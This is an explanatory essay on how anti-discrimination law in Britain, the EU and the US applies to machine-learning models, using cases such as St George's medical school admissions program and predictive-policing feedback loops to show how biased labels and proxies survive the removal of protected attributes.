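# Lawful and unlawful discrimination in machine learning: how prejudice enters training data and why deleting protected attributes may not remove it

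## What discrimination means in statistics and in law

Statisticians use "discrimination" in its older, neutral sense of telling things apart. In 1936 Ronald Fisher published a method of "discriminant" analysis that sorted iris flowers into species by the measurements of their petals and sepals. Within a few years economists were using the same method to separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. A bank's model that separates likely defaulters from likely payers discriminates in this sense, as does an examiner who ranks candidates by their marks. This is not usually controversial in itself, since a credit model has to tell good risks from bad to be useful.

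In law, and in most everyday speech, discrimination has a narrower meaning than in statistics, and an objectionable one. It means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race, or applying a rule to everyone that disadvantages one group without good reason. Machine learning brings the two senses together. Employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and governments use models to tell people apart, and developers build those models from records of the past, including records of prejudiced decisions. Deleting sex or race from the data, the obvious remedy, often does less than people expect and sometimes does harm.

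In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses separate words for the two senses. "Differentiation" is the neutral term and implies no judgement about whether the act is fair or lawful, while "discrimination" refers only to the objectionable or illegal kind.

Most differentiation is lawful, including some that many people would call unfair. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a lender whose model turns down an applicant for owning an Android phone and not an iPhone. The phone may reveal something about income, but it is a poor reason to refuse a particular person a loan. In British law the refusal is nonetheless permissible, because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic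 on which the law forbids certain distinctions. (The answer could change if Android owners came disproportionately from one ethnic group, for reasons that the rules on indirect discrimination make clear.)

A distinction is unlawful only if it involves a protected attribute, occurs in a field the law covers, and has no available justification. An employer who picks staff by religion usually breaks the law, but a person who picks friends that way does not, because the law doesn't cover friendship. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine attributes: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. It applies to work, services and public functions, premises, education and associations, which cover most of the settings where an organisation might use a model, including credit and housing.

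European Union law is patchier. The race directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, social security, healthcare, and goods and services, including housing. The employment directive, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Separate directives cover sex. In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis (2021) call the result a "massive gap", because sellers increasingly use algorithms to profile customers and the EU directives do not stop them from profiling by age or disability. The directives expressly allow member states to go further in their own law.

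### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under section 13 of the *Equality Act*, A directly discriminates against B if, because of a protected attribute, A treats B less favourably than A treats or would treat others. A claimant therefore needs less favourable treatment, a comparison with a real or hypothetical person, and a causal link between the treatment and the attribute. The race and employment directives use nearly the same words, but add that the comparison must be with a person in a comparable situation.

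British courts ask whether the attribute was the reason for the treatment, and Sargeant and Magnusson stress that a decision-maker's good intentions are no defence. The victim does not need to have the attribute. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Equality Act*, an employer commits direct race discrimination by rejecting a white applicant with an African-sounding name in the mistaken belief that the applicant is black.

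In another example from the notes, an employer hires a man over a woman on the assumption that women lack the strength for the job. The employer may have nothing against women, but is using sex as a stand-in for strength, just as a statistical model uses any feature that correlates with the outcome. Even if the assumption holds on average, it is no defence, because the ban on direct discrimination covers accurate generalisations as well as false ones. A woman strong enough for the job is entitled to an assessment of her own strength. The same objection applies to a model that receives sex as an input and marks women down for it, however good its statistics.

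Indirect discrimination starts from a rule that makes no mention of the attribute. Under section 19, A applies to B a "provision, criterion or practice", and four things must be true of it:

- A applies it, or would apply it, to people who do not share B's attribute as well as to those who do.
- It puts people who share B's attribute at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
- It puts B at that disadvantage.
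- A cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The explanatory notes on section 19 describe an employer who requires all staff to work a shift pattern that a mother cannot combine with childcare. The pattern puts women at a disadvantage because they are more likely than men to look after children, so the employer must justify it. The notes also describe a training company that always holds its selection exercises on Saturdays, which deters an observant Jewish engineer from applying. A minimum score on a predictive model fits the definition as well as a shift pattern does. The claimant does not have to show that the rule harms every member of the group or explain why it harms the group. Since 2024, a person outside the group who suffers substantively the same disadvantage can also bring a claim.

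The two kinds of discrimination differ most in the defences available. Indirect discrimination has a general defence. Under the directives, a legitimate aim must objectively justify the rule, and the means must be "appropriate and necessary". The training company would have to identify a real need that Saturday selection serves and show that it could not reasonably meet that need in a way that excluded fewer people, such as by holding selection on a Tuesday.

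Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only narrow exceptions. The most important in employment is the occupational requirement. EU member states may allow a difference of treatment where the attribute is a "genuine and determining" requirement of the job, the objective is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. A typical example is a women's refuge that hires only women as counsellors. The law also allows positive action to offset existing disadvantage, and in Britain a person who is not disabled cannot claim disability discrimination because an employer treated a disabled person better.

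Age is the only protected characteristic for which the *Equality Act* lets a defendant justify direct discrimination by the proportionality test that applies to indirect discrimination (section 13(2)). Article 6 of the employment directive also allows direct age discrimination to be justified, and gives examples such as a minimum age or length of service for a post, or a maximum age for recruits where training takes so long that an older entrant would retire soon after finishing it. The law presumably treats age differently because everyone passes through every age, and because much ordinary policy (pensions, school, seniority) depends on it. An employer that openly uses age in a model therefore needs a good argument and may well have one, but an employer whose model marks people down for race cannot use that defence.

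The rules of proof suit statistical evidence fairly well. Under the race directive, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. National rules may allow claimants to establish indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics.

A claimant's choice between alleging direct and indirect discrimination can decide the case, and machine learning makes that choice harder. When a model is opaque, it can be difficult to show that anyone was treated worse because of a protected attribute, and much easier to show that one group fared worse. Gerards and Xenidis therefore expect claims to shift towards indirect discrimination, which worries them because the defence to such claims is more open-ended. The distinction between the two is not fixed, since courts in Britain and the EU have sometimes treated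 a criterion that coincides exactly with a protected attribute as if it were the attribute.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has a similar pair of concepts under different names. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes cover age, credit and housing. Disparate treatment is the nearest equivalent of direct discrimination, but it is narrower because a claimant generally has to prove that the employer meant to treat people differently on a forbidden ground. Disparate impact is the nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination, and American courts developed it from one case about a power station.

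Duke Power ran the Dan River Steam Station in North Carolina. Before the Act, the company confined its Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. From 1955 it required a high school diploma for entry to the other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect in July 1965, it added two aptitude tests. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White workers who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the better jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

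Willie Griggs and other Black workers sued, but the lower courts found no intention to discriminate behind the requirements. On 8 March 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the workers. Employers could not demand qualifications that were discriminatory in effect unless they proved them necessary for the job (Yearley, 2023, *U.S. Supreme Court Bans Discrimination in Hiring*). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act reached practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". According to EBSCO's account of the case, the resulting test requires an employer to prove that a requirement is relevant to the work once statistics show that it screens out one race.

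For twenty years, disparate impact rested on the courts' reading of Title VII, and in 1989 the Supreme Court made it much easier for employers to defend their practices. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into the statute. Knappenberger (2026) describes the three steps of a claim in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a news report on the federal government's recent turn against the doctrine. First, the worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. Under the 1991 Act, the employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer and discriminate less.

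Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces all this to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, and argues that the question applies as much to a machine that scores résumés as to a diploma requirement. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a disparity. An employer whose test screens out women therefore cannot lower the pass mark for women alone.

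In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for judging whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Under their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the agencies compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

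Suppose that 80 men and 60 women apply to a firm, which hires 40 of the men and 21 of the women.

| | Applied | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Women | 60 | 21 | 35% |

The women's rate divided by the men's is 35 / 50 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the firm fails. Had it hired three more women, for a total of 24, its rate for women would have been 40% and the ratio exactly 0.80, which passes. With numbers this small, a standard significance test would not rule out chance, because a gap at least this wide would occur about 8 times in 100 even if the firm had hired without regard to sex.

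The rule can also miss a real gap. A firm that hires 4,000 of 8,000 men and 2,700 of 6,000 women has hiring rates of 50% and 45%. The ratio of 0.90 passes the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap this large far less than once in a million times. The guidelines address both problems by letting the agencies disregard a large gap based on small numbers, or act on a smaller one that is statistically and practically significant. Failing the four-fifths rule is only the first of the three steps, and a firm that fails it may still have a good defence.

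Europe has no equivalent of this number. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell review the EU case law and find that courts deliberately avoid fixed thresholds. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what statistics to admit and how much disparity is too much, and their answers vary with the kind of harm and the history of the group. A developer therefore cannot run a test that certifies a model as lawful in Europe. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law, but they warn that without a standard measure, an organisation can pick whichever one makes its own system look fairest. They propose a common statistical baseline for evidence and would leave the verdict to the judge.

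### How a model learns from labels

Most of the models at issue come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that already include the answer. A lender, for example, might have records of 100,000 past loans. For each borrower, the records contain features, which are facts the lender knew when it made the decision, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. They also contain a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring the model's outputs as close as it can to the recorded labels. A new applicant has features but no label yet, so the model uses the features to make a prediction, such as a 7% chance of default.

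To turn a prediction into a decision, the lender has to choose a cut-off, which depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If a repaid loan earns £500 and a default costs £4,500, the lender breaks even at a 10% chance of default, since 0.9 × 500 = 0.1 × 4,500. It will lend to an applicant with a 7% chance of default and turn away one with a 12% chance.

The choice of label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Zuiderveen Borgesius starts with the example of a spam filter, where people mark e-mails as spam or not spam and mostly agree. They would agree much less about which employees are "good". An employer could choose those who sell the most or those who are never late, and the second choice would disadvantage people who can only afford to live far from work. Often the records don't contain the outcome of interest. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines an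 actuary who wants to tell a parole board which prisoners will reoffend. No file shows exactly who reoffended, since some offenders escape arrest and courts convict some innocent people, so the actuary instead uses whether earlier parolees were convicted again within five years.

Whatever the label is, training rewards agreement with it. A small example shows how literally this is true. Suppose the lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, with "approved" as the label, and that 100 of the files are identical except for the applicant's sex. The officers approved 35 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women. A common measure of error is the average squared distance between prediction and label, where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the model predicts a value q for the women, its error on them is

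0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q²

which is smallest at q = 0.4, the rate at which the officers approved women. For the men the best prediction is 0.7. Now suppose a developer thinks the officers were prejudiced and makes the model predict 0.7 for everybody. The error on the women rises from 0.24 to 0.33. By the only standard the training process has, the fairer model is the worse one.

Testing will not expose the problem either. Developers normally hold back some of the records and check the finished model against them, but the women in those records dealt with the same officers, so high accuracy means that the model has copied the officers well. This does not depend on the invented figures. Minimising squared error drives the prediction for any kind of applicant towards the average label of past applicants of that kind, whether merit, luck or prejudice produced that average.

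Prejudice can enter this process through the labels, the features or the sample. Labels can record the judgement of prejudiced people, as in the example, or they can measure what they stand for more accurately in one group than in another, which researchers call label bias. Whoever chooses the features may pick facts that describe one group in detail and another only crudely, or facts that earlier unequal treatment has shaped. The sample may contain too few or too many members of a group, or only people whom an earlier decision let through. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, uses finer categories and adds the case of an organisation that discriminates on purpose and blames the model.

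### Proxies and the blind model

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. The standard example is the American zip code, which reveals a good deal about race because so many neighbourhoods are segregated. Tschantz also mentions taste in music. Features that are each only weakly related to a protected attribute can predict it well when combined.

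People use the word "proxy" loosely, and Tschantz separates several things it covers. One is capacity, or how well someone could guess the protected attribute from the feature. Another is use, or whether the model's output depends on the feature. A lender may hold zip codes, which could reveal race, but have a model that ignores them. Capacity varies in degree and by place. A feature might track race closely in Atlanta but not at all across the state of Georgia, so a developer who checks for proxies on national data may miss one that matters in the city where an employer is hiring. Models also rely on proxies for different reasons. Sometimes a model uses one only because the developer removed the protected attribute, and the proxy substitutes for it. In other cases the feature improves prediction even alongside the attribute, so the model would have used both.

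Computer scientists call a protected attribute redundantly encoded when the other features together contain enough information to recover it. The data then contain the attribute twice, in its own column and spread across the others. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, without singling out sex or race. If loan officers approved women less often than men, features that distinguish women in the files, such as a part-time job or a gap in employment, will predict refusal, and training will give them weight.

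A blind model does not receive the protected attribute as an input when it scores a person, while an aware model does. The research literature calls the blind approach "fairness through unawareness". Some techniques use the attribute during training but withhold it afterwards, and these still produce a blind model.

Blindness rests on a good intuition, although most researchers, as Tschantz notes, think poorly of it as a safeguard. The lender's 100 files differ only in the applicant's sex, so once sex is deleted, the model cannot tell the men from the women. It must give them all the same prediction, 0.55, and the officers' preference for men disappears from the scores. More generally, a blind model always gives the same score to two people whose remaining features are the same, whatever their sex or race. Explicit unequal treatment is central to what the law on direct discrimination and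 disparate treatment forbids, and blindness ends it, even when it is based on a true average.

Blindness is also easy to check, because an auditor can read the list of inputs and see whether sex is on it. Testing for indirect discrimination takes much more work. Someone must know the sex or race of the people affected, choose the groups to compare, decide how large a gap is too large and weigh the justification, and reasonable people can disagree at every stage. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, lists ease of checking as a merit of deletion, since an organisation can document which attributes it left out and give a regulator an audit trail. The same entry warns that finding every proxy is practically impossible when the data have many features, and that accuracy may suffer if the deleted attribute held legitimate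 information. The audit trail shows only what the organisation removed, so Duke Power could have produced a flawless one for its diploma rule, which took no account of race.

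## A medical school program that copied its human selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and rejected three-quarters of them on the application form alone. Roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so the first reading of the forms settled most cases. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial, gives these figures and describes what happened after the school began using a computer for that first reading.

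Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the staff who read the forms. In the 1970s he began writing a program to do this, mainly to save time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to make selection fairer by holding every applicant to the same standard. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. He modified the rules until, by 1979, the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. That year both the program and the human assessors graded the applicants. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

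Franglen used the panel's gradings the way labels are used to train a model, judging each version of the program by how closely it matched them. He adjusted the rules by hand, however, so this was not machine learning in today's sense.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that investigators later found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 points for being a woman. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed only about 500 people, so up to one interview in eight may have gone to the wrong person. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 of them would have received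 an offer.

### How two lecturers exposed it

William Evans, a junior administrator who ran the program, raised concerns about it in 1984. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential, in case it reached Joe Collier, a senior lecturer known for his interest in racial discrimination. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 while Evans was processing forms, and seeing on the screen that Evans had to enter each applicant's sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37.

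A higher score was worse, and Evans explained that only the first version of the applicant would get an interview. (IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, which doesn't fit Collier's account, but its penalties of 15 and 3 add up to the same gap of 18.) Franglen then came in, and Collier told him that the program was illegal. Franglen replied, "It used to be worse."

Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act 1976. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions in *Medical school admissions* (1988), published on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard 1988). The commission chose not to serve a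 formal notice. The school scrapped the program, tried to trace the people it had wronged and offered places to three of them. Collier's colleagues ostracised him, and some told him that he had forfeited any chance of a professorship, though he eventually became a professor and received a public apology.

It is hard to say how many people at St George's knew that the program took account of race. According to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), the school's defence was that it had no idea. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff noticed the rules on name and birthplace during an internal review. Franglen correctly told them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions, but also assured them that the rules would make little difference. The commission criticised the many staff who had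 never found out what the program contained, as well as those who knew and failed to report it.

### Why written weights were easier to prove than habits

Burke and Collier had already tried to expose discrimination by human selectors. For a paper published in 1986, they counted the names that did not look European on lists of final-year students at London medical schools, according to the Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*. The low numbers suggested discrimination but could not show why any particular person had been rejected. Nobody knew how many people from ethnic minorities had applied, because the application form had no question about ethnicity, and a school could reply that its successful applicants had better grades.

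When a human selector marks down an applicant for a foreign name, the only record is a low grade, which could have many innocent explanations. Franglen's program contained the penalty as a number. Anyone with access to the program could also score the same applicant twice, changing only sex and race, as Collier did. This is close to an ideal test for direct discrimination, because nothing else can explain a difference between the two scores. An investigator can't easily run the test on human selectors, who may remember the first form when they see the second, or grade more fairly because they suspect a test.

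St George's admitted a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most of its London rivals, so the make-up of its student body did not reveal the discrimination. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge reports that one reason was clearing, the late round in which universities fill empty places once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian students at St George's, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Many good applicants from minorities apparently missed out at the first stage and got in later on their grades. The comparison with other schools worried Lowry and Macpherson. If St George's could discriminate like this and still have one of the better records, the schools where people did the screening, with no program for anyone to inspect, might well have been worse.

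The commission recommended that the application form ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with all who applied. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. The national admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

### Why the test of accuracy could not reveal the prejudice

Before relying on the program, the school tested only how well it copied the human selectors' decisions. It passed, as had the lender's model trained on its loan officers' decisions. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. But it did make that bias more uniform, because applicants who might once have had an unprejudiced reader were now penalized like the others.

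Removing the penalties would have lowered the program's score on that test, perhaps by a lot. Suppose it agreed with the selectors on 95% of 2,000 decisions. (A correlation of 95% is a different measure, but the argument is the same.) Without the penalties, up to 60 rejected applicants would have gained an interview and, if the number of interviews stayed fixed, up to 60 others would have lost one. Selectors with the old preferences would have disagreed with most of these changes, so agreement could have fallen as low as 89%. A developer who saw that drop would probably have thought it was a mistake and restored the penalties.

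Records shaped by discrimination are not easy to correct. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) gives the example of an employer that has marked down disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that to correct such records, a developer would need to know what the assessment should have been, or how a person would have performed if nobody had discriminated against them, and the records contain neither.

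In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) avoided this difficulty by creating the prejudice themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20. They treated these scores as the truth, although the scores may have had biases of their own. They then created false scores by raising the men's and lowering the women's, each by an average of up to 2.5 points, and trained models to predict them.

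The models copied the prejudice in the labels even though gender was not one of their inputs. They worked from embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, in this case the applicants' résumés, essays, transcripts and reference letters. When Isley and colleagues admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women fell as the bias in the labels grew, and it was close to zero at the largest bias. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men had displaced stronger women.

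Isley and colleagues also trained models on only 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. These models were more accurate than the full-text models when judged against the true scores, but less accurate when judged against the false ones. A school that had only the false scores, as St George's did, would have wrongly picked a full-text model.

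Medical schools are still interested in automating this step. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on five years of applications to the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, with "invited for interview" as the label. The model matched the school's decision for 88% of the applicants in a held-out test set. Unlike Franglen, the researchers withheld names and birthplaces, checked which features drove the predictions, and compared results across ethnic groups. They acknowledge that the interview decisions may contain the biases they hoped to remove, and that a more consistent process might make a systemic bias worse. The 88% figure measures agreement with the school's decisions, so it doesn't show whether the model made such a bias worse.

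### What hiding names would have done

Withholding surname and birthplace from the finished program at St George's would have ended the racial penalty, because the program had no other way to classify applicants by race. It is less clear whether hiding names from the school's human selectors, or from a program that could learn from the rest of the form, would have done the same.

Some evidence supported hiding names from selectors. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. The researchers proposed anonymous application forms.

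*Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) describes a trial at Leeds medical school with applicants for entry in 1998. A clerk went over each name, e-mail address, signature and country of birth with a red marker, which left the words legible on the form but not on a photocopy. Two tutors from a team of three then scored each of the 2,047 applications out of 20, one from the open form and the other from the blind copy. Two other clerks had sorted the applicants by whether their names sounded European.

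Hiding the names took a lot of work, since a name could appear up to 15 times on one form, and it often failed to conceal an applicant's ethnicity. Tutors reading copies with the names hidden still identified 29% of the applicants from ethnic minorities, and one tutor identified nearly half. The clues were mostly in personal statements, where applicants described cultural activities and beliefs, and in exam passes in Asian languages. Tutors' results varied partly because one of them did not count a language exam as sufficient evidence.

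Applicants with non-European names scored lower. Those with European names averaged 29.2 out of a combined 40 points, compared with 27.7 for minority applicants whom the blind tutor identified and 27.2 for those who went unidentified. Many applicants were close to the borderline, so a gap of 1.5 to 2 points affected a lot of decisions. But hiding the names did not narrow the gap. Among the unidentified applicants, for whom the blinding had worked, the difference between blind and open scores was the same as among Europeans. The identified applicants did about a quarter of a point better on the blind copy, relative to Europeans, but this could easily have been chance.

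Lumb and Vail concluded that direct discrimination by the tutors did not explain the gap, and they advised against anonymous forms. The first conclusion seems reasonable for Leeds in that year, although, as they acknowledge, the tutors knew about the study and may have behaved better than usual. But the gap could still have been unfair. The tutors awarded points for criteria such as outside activities and "career insight", and at the time only A-level grades had been shown to predict how students would do. If the other criteria favoured some groups for no good reason, removing names from the forms would not have changed that. The Leeds result is also weak evidence about selectors like those at St George's, whose grades Franglen had matched with a 15-point penalty. Hiding names from them would probably have helped, at least for applicants whose forms gave no other clue.

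Larger trials later found much the same as Leeds. *Minimising the risks of unconscious bias in university admissions* (2017), by the national admissions service UCAS, reports on six universities that hid names on about 24,000 applications in total. None found conclusive evidence that this changed who got in, although several only compared their results with earlier years, which is a weak test. At one university, hiding names at first prevented staff from linking applicants to records showing that they had been in care or had taken part in an access scheme, so these applicants did not get the reduced offers they would normally have received.

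A model can pick up much fainter clues than a tutor can. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite their applications to remove signs of gender, including names, pronouns, titles and references to fraternities or sororities. They then trained a second model to guess each applicant's gender from what remained. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, it could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With only the 396 relevant measures, the figure was 62%. Drawing up such a list takes a lot of work with admissions staff, and prejudiced scores can still distort how much weight a model gives each measure.

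## Crime predictions trained on arrest records

Franglen's program copied the choices of a handful of selectors, while a model that predicts crime learns from those of a whole police force, because its training records show which offences the police found and whom they arrested. The label is usually an arrest, used as a proxy for an offence.

Like the reconvictions in Tschantz's parole example, arrests include some innocent people and miss many offenders. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, quotes FBI figures on how many crimes American police "cleared", usually by arresting someone: 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police missed offenders evenly, a model would understate everyone's risk by the same factor and still rank people correctly. But they often don't. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*,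 treat arrests as a case of label bias, because Black and white Americans who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. (Past spending can fail in a similar way as a measure of medical need.)

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 residents, 20% of whom commit an offence during the year. The police catch half of the offenders in Northside and a quarter of those in Southside, so their records show 100 offenders in Northside and 50 in Southside, or 10% and 5% of residents. A model trained on these records and given only a person's district will predict a 10% risk of offending for Northside residents and a 5% risk for Southside residents. The predicted risk is twice as high in Northside because the police catch a larger share of offenders there, even though residents of both districts offend at the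 same rate.

If everyone in Northside is Black and everyone in Southside is white, district and race carry the same information, so deleting race changes no prediction. Deleting race also makes no difference in a more mixed city, as long as the police treat everyone within a district alike. Suppose Black residents make up 80% of Northside and 20% of Southside. District still accounts for the whole difference in the records, so with or without race, the model predicts an average risk of 9% for Black residents and 6% for white residents, although both groups offend at a rate of 20%.

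Anyone who knew the detection rates could correct the records by dividing 10% by a half and 5% by a quarter. Those rates can't be calculated from police records, because the records don't include the offences the police missed. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. They note that developers often predict arrests for violent offences instead, where researchers believe the bias is smaller.

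### How patrols can confirm their own predictions

Bad labels do more damage when the police use the predictions to decide where to patrol next. Suppose the police detect offences in proportion to the time they spend in a district, and that Northside got twice as many patrols as Southside this year. If the department divides next year's patrols according to the model's predictions, Northside again gets twice as many. The police again detect half of the offences there and a quarter of those in Southside, so the records still show rates of 10% and 5%. The false difference persists, and each new year of data seems to confirm it. If the department instead sent every patrol to the district with the higher predicted risk, the police would detect three-quarters of the offences in Northside and none in Southside, and the records would show rates of 15% and zero.

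In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in the drug records of Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

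Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm, which borrows from models of earthquakes and aftershocks, gives each place a background rate of crime and temporarily raises the predicted rate there after each recorded crime. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company's founders described it as race-neutral. For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares of the city the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups and, according to the American Mathematical Society's account of the study, slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

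For that first result, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find no extra crime. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and included the added crimes in the data for the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how strong it would be in a real city.

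PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime at all. The company's Brian MacDonald told the news site Mic that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The objection is fair if the Oakland figures are used to measure PredPol's own service, but the company thereby concedes that labels drawn from police records can reflect enforcement as well as crime. Others objected that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Reports from the public are also biased, since people who distrust the police call them less often, and Lum and Isaac say that nobody knows the net effect of the two sources of bias.

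In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve mathematically. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The officer discovers crime at the district's true rate, so the policing itself is unprejudiced. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

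Ensign and colleagues show that when A and B have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a share of red that depends on luck and the starting records, instead of the correct half. This long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends here only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. An urn that starts with 10 red balls and 5 black ones will end up, on average, two-thirds red. The department never learns that the districts have the same crime rate, because it records nothing in a district the officer doesn't visit. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, cite British research that similarly found that existing algorithms produced feedback loops even when the starting crime history was random.

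Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. But if B's current share of the balls is x, its expected share of the next balls added is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

which is larger than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 it is 0.524, and at x = 0.9 it is 0.908. B's share therefore keeps drifting upwards, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it reaches 100%. The officer stops going to A, which has almost as much crime.

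With rates this close, though, the number of black balls would have to multiply about 30 billion times for the average drift to carry B from half of the urn to nine-tenths. The loop becomes a practical worry when crime rates differ by more than this, or when the model discards old records, as PredPol's does.

Ensign and colleagues tested such a case with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 balls, and the drug-use estimates implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the simulated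 share was closer to the correct one but still wrong.

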